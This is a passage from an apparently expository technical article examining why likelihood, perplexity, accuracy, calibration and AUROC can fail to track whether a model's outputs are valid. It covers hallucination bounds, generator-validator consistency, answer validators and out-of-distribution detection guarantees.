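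Newer methods start with higher correlations but show the same pattern. In *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026), the best method without assay results was ProSST, which uses a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence and had an average correlation of 0.597. Training on 5% of the measurements gave 0.686, and training on 50% gave 0.825. Much of the missing information is therefore in a model's internal features, but finding it requires measurements.

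High confidence from a protein structure model doesn't replace these measurements either. *A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* describes designed proteins that were insoluble, even though a model had predicted they would fold into the intended shape with high probability.

A model can also learn from assay results which function matters. A mutation can make an enzyme more stable but less active, so the mutant ranks above the original in a stability assay and below it in an activity assay. A likelihood ranks the two versions in a single order, which must be wrong for one of the assays.

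## Does a language model's probability for an answer track whether the answer is correct?

Comparing answers to the same question avoids some of the problems of comparing unrelated sentences, but a model's probability for an answer still depends on how many correct answers there are, how common each one is and how people usually word it. An answer may have a low probability because it is wrong or because it is one of many correct answers.

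Even so, Kalai and colleagues prove a mathematical link between how well a model's probabilities separate valid strings from errors and how often the model generates errors. Their theorem mainly concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

### From misclassified strings to generated errors

Let V be the set of plausible strings that are valid and E the set of plausible strings that are errors. The training source p produces only valid strings, and the model gives each string x a probability p̂(x).

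We can turn the model into a validity classifier by labelling x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and an error otherwise. (A model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors would give each one exactly 1/|E|.) The test data for this classifier are a mixture. Half of the strings come from the training source, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The theorem states that

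generated error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generated error rate is the share of the model's samples that fall in E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability of strings above the threshold under the model and under the training source. If 80% of training strings and 78% of the model's samples are above the threshold, δ is 0.02.

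The proof treats the strings above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the errors that it labels valid. Each of these has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test mixture, and the model assigns it more than 1/|E|, which is twice as much. The model's total probability for these errors is therefore at least twice their share of the mixture.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid strings, which it labels as errors. Let b be the training source's total probability below the threshold. These strings make up b/2 of the mixture, so twice their share is b. The model's total probability below the threshold is at least b − δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors therefore account for at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the results for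 the two sides of the threshold gives the theorem.

For a person's birthday, |V| is 1 and |E| is 364. If the misclassification rate is 10% and δ is 0.02, the generated error rate is at least

2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0.02 = 0.177

So at least 17.7% of the dates the model generates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues also count "I don't know" as a valid answer, which raises |V| to 2 and lowers the bound to 17.5%.

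Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of 80% of people and gives every date a probability of 1/365 for the rest. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier labels all dates for the other 20% as errors, including the correct ones. It therefore mislabels 20% of the valid half of the mixture, which gives a misclassification rate of 10%. Here δ is zero, so the bound on the model's error rate is 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

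In this example, the model's probabilities track correctness very well. Memorised dates have a probability of 1 and are always right, while guesses have a probability of 1/365 and are right one time in 365. A user who could see the probabilities would know which dates to ignore. The theorem limits how accurate a model's samples can be, but it doesn't imply that the model's probabilities are uninformative.

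A real model may behave similarly. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over many dates.

### Calibration at the threshold

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is by imagining that the probability of every string above the threshold is multiplied by a factor s, and that all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. At s = 1, the derivative of the training loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, some small change in s would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should finish training with a small δ.

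However, the incentive to rescale the probabilities can be weak. If the training source has 80% of its probability above the threshold and the model has 70%, then δ is 0.1 and the best rescaling would lower the average loss by only 0.026 nats per string. That is very little for a text whose total loss is hundreds of nats, so the argument is more convincing for short factual answers than for long texts.

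Kalai and colleagues also point to GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions, where its probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This fits their argument, though choosing one of four letters is much simpler than writing an answer.

A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. If the model in the birthday example answers "I don't know" for the 20% of people whose birthdays it hasn't memorised, it makes no errors. But all of its answers are then above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training source's, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. Later training can teach a model to answer this way. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that errors are inevitable for every language model. A system can avoid them by looking up some answers in a database, using a calculator for sums and otherwise replying "I don't know".

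### A good validity classifier can still generate errors

The inequality gives a minimum error rate, so it can't show that a model is reliable. Suppose that for every person, a model gives the correct birthday a probability of 0.9 and 1 January a probability of 0.1, and that nobody in the data was born on 1 January. One in ten of its answers is wrong. But the classifier mislabels only one of the 364 wrong dates, so its misclassification rate is 1/728, or 0.14%, and the bound is 2/728 − 1/364 = 0.

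The theorem holds only when the test picks errors uniformly, so a developer who measures misclassification on mistakes that people or models commonly make can't use the formula. If every wrong date in the test were 1 January, for example, the classifier would mislabel all of them, for a misclassification rate of 50%. The formula would then give a minimum error rate of almost 100%, although the true rate is still 10%.

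For open-ended text, the threshold is unknown because nobody can count the plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor can estimate δ by comparing training samples with the model's output, but the auditor would first need a value for |E|, the number of plausible errors.

The bound is also empty for true-or-false questions, because |V|/|E| is then 1. For questions with C options and exactly one correct answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a different bound:

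error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible misclassification rate

The last factor is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve with any threshold. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The two words before the gap are the same in both sentences, so the model's misclassification rate is at least 1/2. With C = 2, its error rate is also at least 1/2.

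A better type of model would fix this error but wouldn't help with an unknown birthday. Counting letters also seems to depend on the type of model. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and found one.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They assume error-free training data and expect higher error rates when the data contain errors. They also count a long answer as an error if it contains a single falsehood. If a biography makes 30 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the biography has a 26% chance of counting as an error, even though nearly everything in it is right.

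### Facts that occur once in the training data

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), links the error rate to a quantity one can count in the training data. It considers arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts, such as that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday.

They rely on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If ten draws produce A three times, B and C twice each, and D, E and F once each, the estimate is 3/10.

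A calibrated model has to give statements missing from its training data a total probability about equal to the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. The data don't show which of the missing statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

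The bound is approximate, which matters for smaller datasets. The 2025 version of the result, by Kalai and colleagues, subtracts δ, 2/|E| and a third term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The third term is 0.005 for a billion examples. For a million it is 0.12, which by itself would lower the bound from 20% to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the bound by memorising every fact in its data and guessing evenly about the rest, as in the birthday example.

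Kalai and Vempala define calibration for pieces of information instead of tokens, because a trigram model can be well calibrated about the next word and still write gibberish. Their lower bound on hallucination doesn't cover arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules. Most real article titles appear in many places, so the bound also doesn't explain why language models have invented many titles. Those errors need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity.

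Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid errors just by being badly calibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A calibrated model must innovate when many facts are missing from the data, but they prove that innovation leads to falsehoods with high probability whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps making new statements. A model asked for a date can avoid the problem by answering "I don't know", because it then proposes no new date.

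This conclusion depends on an assumption, which Das and Srivastava share with Kalai and Vempala, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but not for spelling or arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and use it to make new true statements. Their framework also defines a fact as a statement that the training source can produce, so a true statement that the source never makes counts as a falsehood. The result is therefore much stronger for arbitrary facts than for a language model's output in general.

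### A model's answers and its own verdicts

Another way to score an answer is to ask the language model whether the answer is correct and use its probability for "yes". This verdict can conflict with the answer the same model generates, a mismatch known as the generator-validator gap. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

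To measure the gap, they had each model generate an answer and then judge it. A model that approved everything would score perfectly if the test stopped there, so for some tasks they asked for both correct and deliberately incorrect answers, and counted the model as consistent when its verdict matched the request. For other tasks, the model chose between two options in random order. Guessing would give 50% consistency in either case.

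GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average over five tasks, and GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time. The open model Alpaca-30B averaged 59.9% over six tasks. All three models are long out of date. GPT-4's consistency was 95.3% on general-knowledge questions but only 62.0% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to reach a given total.

Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model can give a wrong answer and then approve it. A low consistency score doesn't always mean the verdicts are wrong either. If a model accidentally gives a correct answer when asked for an incorrect one, a correct verdict counts as an inconsistency.

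Agreement does seem to be some evidence of correctness, though. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B further, using only its own answers and verdicts that agreed. The rate of agreement rose from 60% to 93%, and both became more accurate, although the researchers hadn't used any correct labels.

### From agreement to correlation

The 2023 test covers only answers that the model itself generates. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, wanted a measure that also included less probable answers, because people often use language models to judge answers from elsewhere. For each question and candidate answer, they computed two log-odds:

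generator score = ln [p(answer) / (1 − p(answer))]

validator score = ln [p(yes) / p(no)]

In the first formula, they used only the first token of the answer. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two scores over many questions and answers. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line when one score is plotted against the other.

In one example, the most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of" for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, was "fruit", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Olives are botanically fruit, so the continuation was more accurate than the yes-or-no answer.

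They then trained the model to reduce the gap. If one answer had a higher generator probability than another, training raised the probability of "yes" for the first relative to the second. The next table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. The correlations cover only correct answers, because both scores tend to favour correct answers and this raises the correlation over all answers. The rank score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank in the generator's list, so a score of 1 means the correct answer always came first.

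| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Rank score before | Rank score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.548 | 0.875 | 0.194 | 0.221 |
| Replacing a word in context | 0.328 | 0.676 | 0.179 | below 0.001 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.061 | 0.600 | 0.790 | 0.529 |
| General-knowledge questions | 0.194 | 0.568 | 0.528 | 0.096 |

The correlation rose in every task, but the generator became much worse in three of the four, so a higher correlation doesn't imply a more accurate model. On the general-knowledge questions, the share of correct answers that the validator accepted also fell, from 63.7% to 39.8%. The damage isn't inevitable, since Llama models lost little generator accuracy on the last two tasks.

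### Equally correct answers can have different probabilities

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, rejects perfect correlation as a goal. In the paper's example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good validator should accept both with high probability, but a generator should produce "heart attack" more often because it is the more common term.

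Questions with several correct answers have the same problem. If the question asks for a noble gas, the generator has to divide its probability among seven correct answers, while the validator can give each a probability near 1. People mention helium far more often than oganesson, so a generator trained on their text will give helium a much higher probability. RankAlign would train the validator to score helium higher too, although both answers are correct.

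Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues derive a correction from an idealised agent that is uncertain which answers are correct. When asked for a correct answer, the agent gives only answers that it considers correct, and when asked for an incorrect one, only answers that it considers incorrect. Let v be the agent's probability that an answer is correct. Let c be the average chance that it chooses this answer when it considers the answer correct, and w the average chance that it chooses it as an incorrect answer when it considers it incorrect. Then

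p(answer, when asked for a correct one) = v · c

p(answer, when asked for an incorrect one) = (1 − v) · w

Dividing the first by the second gives v/(1 − v) times c/w. If c and w are equal, the ratio equals the odds that the answer is correct.

Suppose v is 0.98 for both helium and oganesson, but the agent chooses helium 30% of the time when it is allowed to and oganesson only 0.1% of the time. When asked for a noble gas, the agent outputs "helium" with probability 0.294 and "oganesson" with probability 0.00098, so helium is 300 times as likely. When asked for something that isn't a noble gas, it gives the same answers with probabilities 0.006 and 0.00002. Dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives a corrected ratio of 49 for both, which matches odds of 0.98 to 0.02.

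Here c and w are unlikely to be equal, because very few things are noble gases. But to rank answers to one question, it is enough that c/w is the same for every answer. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly check their assumption about this ratio, and that a language model lacks their agent's consistent beliefs.

They tested two corrections. The first subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, and the second subtracts its log-probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect answer. Both resemble the likelihood ratios that cancelled the background in genomes. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers to the same prompt, before any further training. The models are the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it and, for programming, Gemma-4-31b-it.

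| Task | Raw log-probability | Minus log-probability without the question | Minus log-probability as an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.645 |
| Writing Python programs | 0.657 | 0.729 | 0.711 |
| Naming members of a category | 0.669 | 0.777 | 0.812 |

Raw probability was therefore a weak guide to correctness, even among answers to one prompt. But the researchers had deliberately made the test hard by writing the correct programs' variable names in capitals, which made those programs improbable. In one instruction-following example, the model also gave a higher probability to a short, generic email than to a longer one that met all the requirements. Some of the gain from the first correction may come from cancelling the effect of length.

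The corrections also brought the generator's scores closer to the validator's in most cases. For instructions, the first correction raised the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.163 to 0.440. For programs, it lowered the correlation from 0.341 to 0.224, although Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues write that both corrections improved it on every task. The same correction still made the scores better at identifying correct programs.

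The researchers then trained models so that their corrected scores would rank answers in the same order as their verdicts. For programs, training with the second correction raised the AUROC to 0.942, while similar training without it reached 0.879. For instructions, it lowered the AUROC to 0.608, from 0.782 for the untrained model with the better correction. Training also used labelled answers, so the gains don't come from consistency alone. The researchers used fixed sets of answers and didn't test whether the trained models write better ones.

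### Checking answers to hard questions

A model's verdicts would be especially useful where nobody knows the answer. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange websites and built validators to screen answers to them. They tested the validators on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts.

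Nie and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models and concluded that, as models improve, their accuracy at judging answers rises faster than their accuracy at answering. The reasoning model o3 answered only 20% of the questions correctly but judged about 65% of other models' answers correctly.

These two accuracies aren't directly comparable because random guessing almost never answers an open question correctly, but it gives the right verdict on an answer half of the time. When most answers are wrong, a validator that rejects all of them is right more than half of the time.

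The most precise validator in Nie and colleagues' detailed results combined two models and several rounds of checking. It was 85.4% accurate. Of the answers it accepted, 40% were correct, and it accepted 24.6% of all correct answers. These figures imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct and that the validator accepted 16 of them, along with 24 wrong ones. Rejecting every answer would have given a higher accuracy of 87%.

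The validator was still useful, because 40% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 13% of all answers. But higher accuracy often came mainly from rejecting more answers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the validator, a more elaborate procedure raised accuracy from 21.6% to 73.2% and lowered the share of correct answers accepted from 90.8% to 16.0%.

How much a "yes" can be trusted also depends on how difficult the questions are. The combined validator accepted 24.6% of correct answers and 5.5% of wrong ones, and 40% of the answers it accepted were correct. If half of all answers had been correct and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, that share would have been 82%.

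Simple validators also overrated answers from their own model or from other models by the same developer, though the more elaborate procedure with o3 largely removed this bias. With a simple prompt, o3 was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering but better at validating.

The best model's answers passed validation on 15% of the unsolved questions. Across all models, 144 answers passed. Nie and colleagues were able to have people check 91 of them, and only 10 were correct. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references that the validator didn't detect.

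## Why do standard test scores miss the mismatch?

Having people check answers, as Nie and colleagues did, is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on scores that a program can compute from test data, usually held-out likelihood, perplexity, accuracy, calibration and AUROC. These are all averages over a set of test strings, so they depend little or not at all on how a model handles strings that are rare in or missing from that set.

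### A model that writes noise 99% of the time

Held-out likelihood is the average log-likelihood a model gives to strings from the training source that weren't in its training data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show that this score can be excellent for a model that produces almost nothing but noise. Take a good model p and a source of noise q, and mix them:

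m(x) = 0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x)

The mixture draws 99% of its strings from q. But q(x) is never negative, so m(x) is at least 0.01 · p(x), and therefore

ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100 = ln p(x) − 4.61

The mixture's loss is at most 4.61 nats higher than p's on a string of any length. If p's loss averages 3 nats per token on a 1,000-token text, its total loss is 3,000 nats and the mixture's is at most 3,004.6. Perplexity rises from 20.09 to at most 20.18. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per pixel value, far less than the 0.11-bit difference between the two Glow models compared earlier.

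If p is exact and q produces only invalid strings, 1% of the mixture's output is valid. By the earlier bound of e⁻ᵈ, this is the lowest share possible for a loss of 4.61 nats.

If q copies training strings instead of producing noise, 99% of the output looks perfect, and the likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. A model that only copies would also produce convincing samples, but it would assign zero probability to every new string. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent.

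The noisy mixture still does well at some tasks. Suppose q picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives it a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and p has a loss of 3 nats per token. After two tokens of real text, p's log-likelihood is 15.6 nats higher than q's, which outweighs p's initial disadvantage of ln 99, or 4.6 nats. By Bayes' rule, the rest of the text then comes from p with a probability of 0.99998, so the mixture would continue almost any prompt well. For the same reason, it would classify real strings about as well as p does.

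One can also mix the noise into the answers. If a model gives a sensible answer 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise, its loss is at most 4.61 nats per answer higher than that of a model that always answers sensibly. For a 500-token answer with a loss of 1 nat per token, this adds less than 1% to the total loss. The increase would be obvious for a one-word answer, so held-out likelihood is a better check on short answers than on long ones.

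The argument proves that a model can have a good likelihood and terrible output, but the mixture is an artificial example, so it doesn't show that real models often have both. Likelihood is still the right score for data compression, because −log₂ p(x) is the number of bits needed to encode x with a code built from the model. The noisy mixture would use at most 6.6 extra bits per file.

### One wrong bit in a long copy

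Perplexity averages the loss over the symbols, so the effect of a single mistake shrinks as the string grows. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this in a theorem about copying, a task in which a model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and then has to write the same bits again.

Suppose the model can copy every initial stretch of one endless bit string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below 1/2. Then for any ε > 0 and every large enough N, the model miscopies some N-bit string whose log-perplexity is below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. A smaller ε may require a larger N. If the model is certain of every bit of the endless string, the log-perplexity of these miscopied strings approaches zero, the value for perfect copying, as N grows.

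The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The numbers that encode positions must stay within a bounded region however long the string gets, as they do in most methods in use. The model must always output its most probable bit, and its log-probabilities must never fall below a fixed limit.

The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to two prompts with the same length and the same last token. For any ε, there is a δ such that if the prompts differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. The value of δ depends on the model but not on the length of the prompts.

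If we cut the endless string off at a length N greater than 1/δ and flip one bit, we change less than a fraction δ of the prompt. The model's probabilities therefore barely change, and it writes out the original string, which is wrong at the flipped bit. The loss from that mistake has a fixed upper limit, so we can make its contribution to the average loss per bit as small as we like by increasing N.

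For example, suppose a model copies 1,000 zeros and gives each one a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is 1.010. If one of the bits is a 1 and the model still gives 0 a probability of 0.99 there, the loss on that bit is 4.61 nats and the perplexity is 1.015. With 100,000 bits, both perplexities round to 1.010, even though one wrong bit makes the whole string wrong, as with the check bit.

Veličković and colleagues tested this by comparing a string of zeros with a string of zeros that ends in a 1, at many lengths. They used a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. As the strings grew, the probability of the zeros mostly stayed high, but the probability of the final 1 collapsed, and the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its reply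 too early, so some of its mistakes probably came from miscounting.

Pasten and colleagues tested several language models for continuity by asking each to continue a string of 190 zeros, then changing symbols at random positions. Every model still predicted 0 in all 100 trials when one symbol was changed. This result supports the continuity theorem, but it isn't evidence of mistakes, because 0 is a sensible guess after a string with one odd symbol. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect, and the copying experiment placed the 1 there, so it wasn't an especially easy case for the theory.

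The theorem doesn't give the string length required for a particular model. Its guarantee is also weaker if the model samples its output instead of always choosing the most probable bit. A model that samples, and gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99, would copy 1,000 zeros correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would almost always fail on both strings. The result also doesn't hold for all Transformers, since Pasten and colleagues found that adjusting the attention weights for the length of the string made models much more sensitive to small changes.

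### When the more accurate model has the worse perplexity

Averaging isn't the only problem. Veličković and colleagues also consider a model that chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence 1 − γ, and is right with accuracy a. Its log-perplexity is

L = −a · ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · ln γ

At an accuracy of 70% and a confidence of 0.6, L is 0.632. For a model with a confidence of 0.9 to match this, it needs an accuracy of

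a′ = (0.632 + ln 0.1) / (ln 0.1 − ln 0.9) = 0.76

A model with 0.9 confidence and 75% accuracy therefore has worse perplexity than the first model, although it makes fewer mistakes. Veličković and colleagues plot a′ against the increase in confidence, and each curve joins models with equal perplexity.

The opposite can happen when a model is less confident than its accuracy justifies. A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has an L of 0.592. Another with 73% accuracy and a confidence of 0.7 has an L of 0.585, so the less accurate model has the better perplexity.

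A model that is 90% confident and 75% accurate is overconfident. Perplexity is partly meant to penalise this, and anyone who relies on the model's probabilities should want it to. If a developer first sets each model's confidence equal to its accuracy, the ranking is correct again in this simple setting, with an L of 0.562 for the 75% accurate model and 0.611 for the 70% accurate one. But the developer needs labelled examples to do this, and the adjustment may be wrong for strings from another source.

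Veličković and colleagues also trained a Transformer to find the parity of strings of up to 16 bits, saving a version every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity was a good way to choose between versions. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate version on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities, because it gave high probability to its wrong answers. The experiment used one small model on a task that is unusually hard to extend to longer strings, so the reversal may be less common in ordinary text.

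### Accuracy and calibration

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct labels on new strings from the training source. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, if a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it assigns with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

Good calibration on average can hide a complete failure on one kind of string. In the earlier corpus of 90 plain sentences and 10 negated ones, a classifier that labels every sentence true with confidence 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every negated sentence.

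Standard scores on a test set from the training source aren't affected by strings that the source never produces. Suppose a source produces ten-bit strings in which the first and last bits are always equal, and the class matches these bits 90% of the time. One classifier predicts the class from the first bit and another from the last bit, both with a confidence of 0.9. They give identical outputs for every string the source produces, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and loss, however large the test set is. But they give opposite labels to a string that begins with 1 and ends with 0, each still with a confidence of 0.9. If the class actually depends on the first bit, the first classifier is still right 90% of the time on such strings, while the second is right 10% of the time.

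*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that if there are n possible inputs, k labels and m inputs with known labels, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the known labels. In the ten-bit example, half of the 1,024 strings never occur. Even with the right label for each of the other 512, there would be 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to label the missing half. Without an assumption that some of these are more plausible than others, the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

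Real problems do have structure. For example, similar inputs usually have similar labels. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) argues that such structure helps with familiar inputs but may not determine the right rule for other inputs. Two smooth, simple rules can nearly agree on familiar inputs and diverge elsewhere. The paper gives an upper limit on how often any method that uses only familiar data, including cross-validation, can choose the right rule. The limit applies when the number of examples is far below σ²/ε², where σ is the noise in the data and ε is the difference between the rules on familiar inputs. If σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, σ²/ε² is 10,000. In the ten-bit example ε is zero, so no number of familiar examples is enough to identify the right rule.

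Held-out accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a classifier's scores detect unfamiliar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 image classifiers with the same architecture and training photographs but different training methods. They tested 21 detection methods on each, using eight sets of unfamiliar pictures. Overall, accuracy and detection AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.04. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard classifier, with a correlation of 0.38 in that range, and declined slightly beyond it. Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs better, but Krumpl and colleagues point out that those studies mixed architectures of different sizes.

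Accuracy and calibration are still the right scores when new strings will come from the same source as the test set, which may be true of a system that sorts one company's standard forms. Both scores measure average performance on strings from that source, so a developer who cares about negated sentences still has to score those separately.

### AUROC depends on the chosen strings

AUROC does use unfamiliar strings, but the score depends on which ones the tester chooses. *RankOOD* (2025) reports scores for detectors on classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. MDSEns, a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 0.982 for handwritten digits but 0.439 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which is worse than guessing. Softmax confidence scored 0.761 for the digits and 0.785 for CIFAR-10. A developer who tested only on digits would therefore choose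 MDSEns, even though it does much worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. Averaging over more datasets doesn't necessarily solve this, since *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) found no clear best method even on average.

AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) warns that the detector with the higher AUROC can be worse at low false-alarm rates. Suppose one detector scores half of the unfamiliar strings above every familiar string and scores the other half no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.75, and it can catch half of the unfamiliar strings with no false alarms. A second detector scores every unfamiliar string above 80% of the familiar ones and below the other 20%. Its AUROC is 0.8, but it catches nothing until the false-alarm rate reaches 20%.

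A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a score distinguishes between kinds of unfamiliar string. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) found that standard scores separated CIFAR-10 photographs well from several kinds of unfamiliar picture, but gave similar values to quite different kinds. Extending the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, they prove that for practically any single score, there are two different sources that the score can't distinguish from each other or from the training source. They propose computing many statistics instead of one. This can help in practice, but the proof also applies to a list of statistics, as long as different strings can share the same values.

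AUROC is still a fair way to compare detectors if the developer knows what inputs to expect. For example, someone who builds a detector for new bacterial genera can test it on recently discovered ones, as Ren and colleagues did.

### Which guarantees are possible

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector trained only on familiar data can come with a guarantee that covers all unfamiliar sources, even if the score is AUROC. Two unfamiliar sources can require opposite rankings of the same strings, as the earlier sources with 80% ones and 40% ones did, and there is no way to tell from familiar data which source will appear.

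Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that assuming no input can come from both sources isn't enough when inputs are made of real numbers, such as a network's features. If half of the incoming inputs are unfamiliar, no learning method can get its expected error rate below 25% for every such pair of sources.

They then ask which further assumptions would help, and distinguish two kinds of guarantee. With a uniform guarantee, the developer can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough for a chosen error rate. With a non-uniform guarantee, some finite number is enough, but that number depends on the unknown source.

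| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between the sources | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| One source has a density that is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
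| The familiar region is convex and its source has a density | Yes | No |

If every unfamiliar input is known to be more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

Limiting the length of strings makes their number finite, but can still leave too many for any practical detector to have a guarantee. Fang and colleagues prove that with finitely many inputs and no overlap, a guarantee is possible if the detector can represent a perfect ranking for every pair of sources. Another of their theorems rules out a guarantee when the number of inputs is too large for the detector's VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a family of functions can produce. For the 10⁹⁴ strings of 20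 tokens, the VC dimension would have to exceed about 10⁹⁰, far beyond that of any network anyone could build.

Assuming a minimum distance reduces the amount of data needed, but not to a practical level. Suppose there are 10³⁰ familiar sentences of 20 tokens, and every unfamiliar string differs from all of them in at least four positions. Then any string that differs from a training sentence in at most three positions can't be unfamiliar. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ such strings for each training sentence. Covering all the familiar sentences this way would take at least 7 trillion training sentences, even if all of those strings were familiar sentences.

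Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a wide gap between the sources. That is plausible for photographs and handwritten digits, but a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one can differ by a single word, and a working protein and a broken one by a single amino acid. If the detector has to flag invalid strings, we can safely infer from a training example only that this exact string is valid, not that similar strings are.

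## Which tests would reveal the mismatch before deployment?

A test set from the training source contains few strings on which likelihood, confidence and validity disagree. A more useful test requires generating or searching for such strings and getting their true labels from a rule, an assay or people. The tester should also decide in advance which result would count as a mismatch.

The bit-string example is a good way to try out such tests because we already know two ways the model's scores can mislead. In the background effect, the 900 background bits outweigh the 100 class bits in the likelihood. In the broken check bit case, a wrong check bit changes neither score.

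### Crossed test sets

In ordinary reviews, style, length and topic vary along with the opinion, so it is hard to tell which affects a score. A crossed test set separates them by including every combination of class features and background features, with about the same number of strings for each. To test a film-review classifier, writers could express the same praise and complaints in plain English, in slang and in the style of a legal letter. The true label is the opinion assigned to the writer, and a second reader confirms that the text expresses it.

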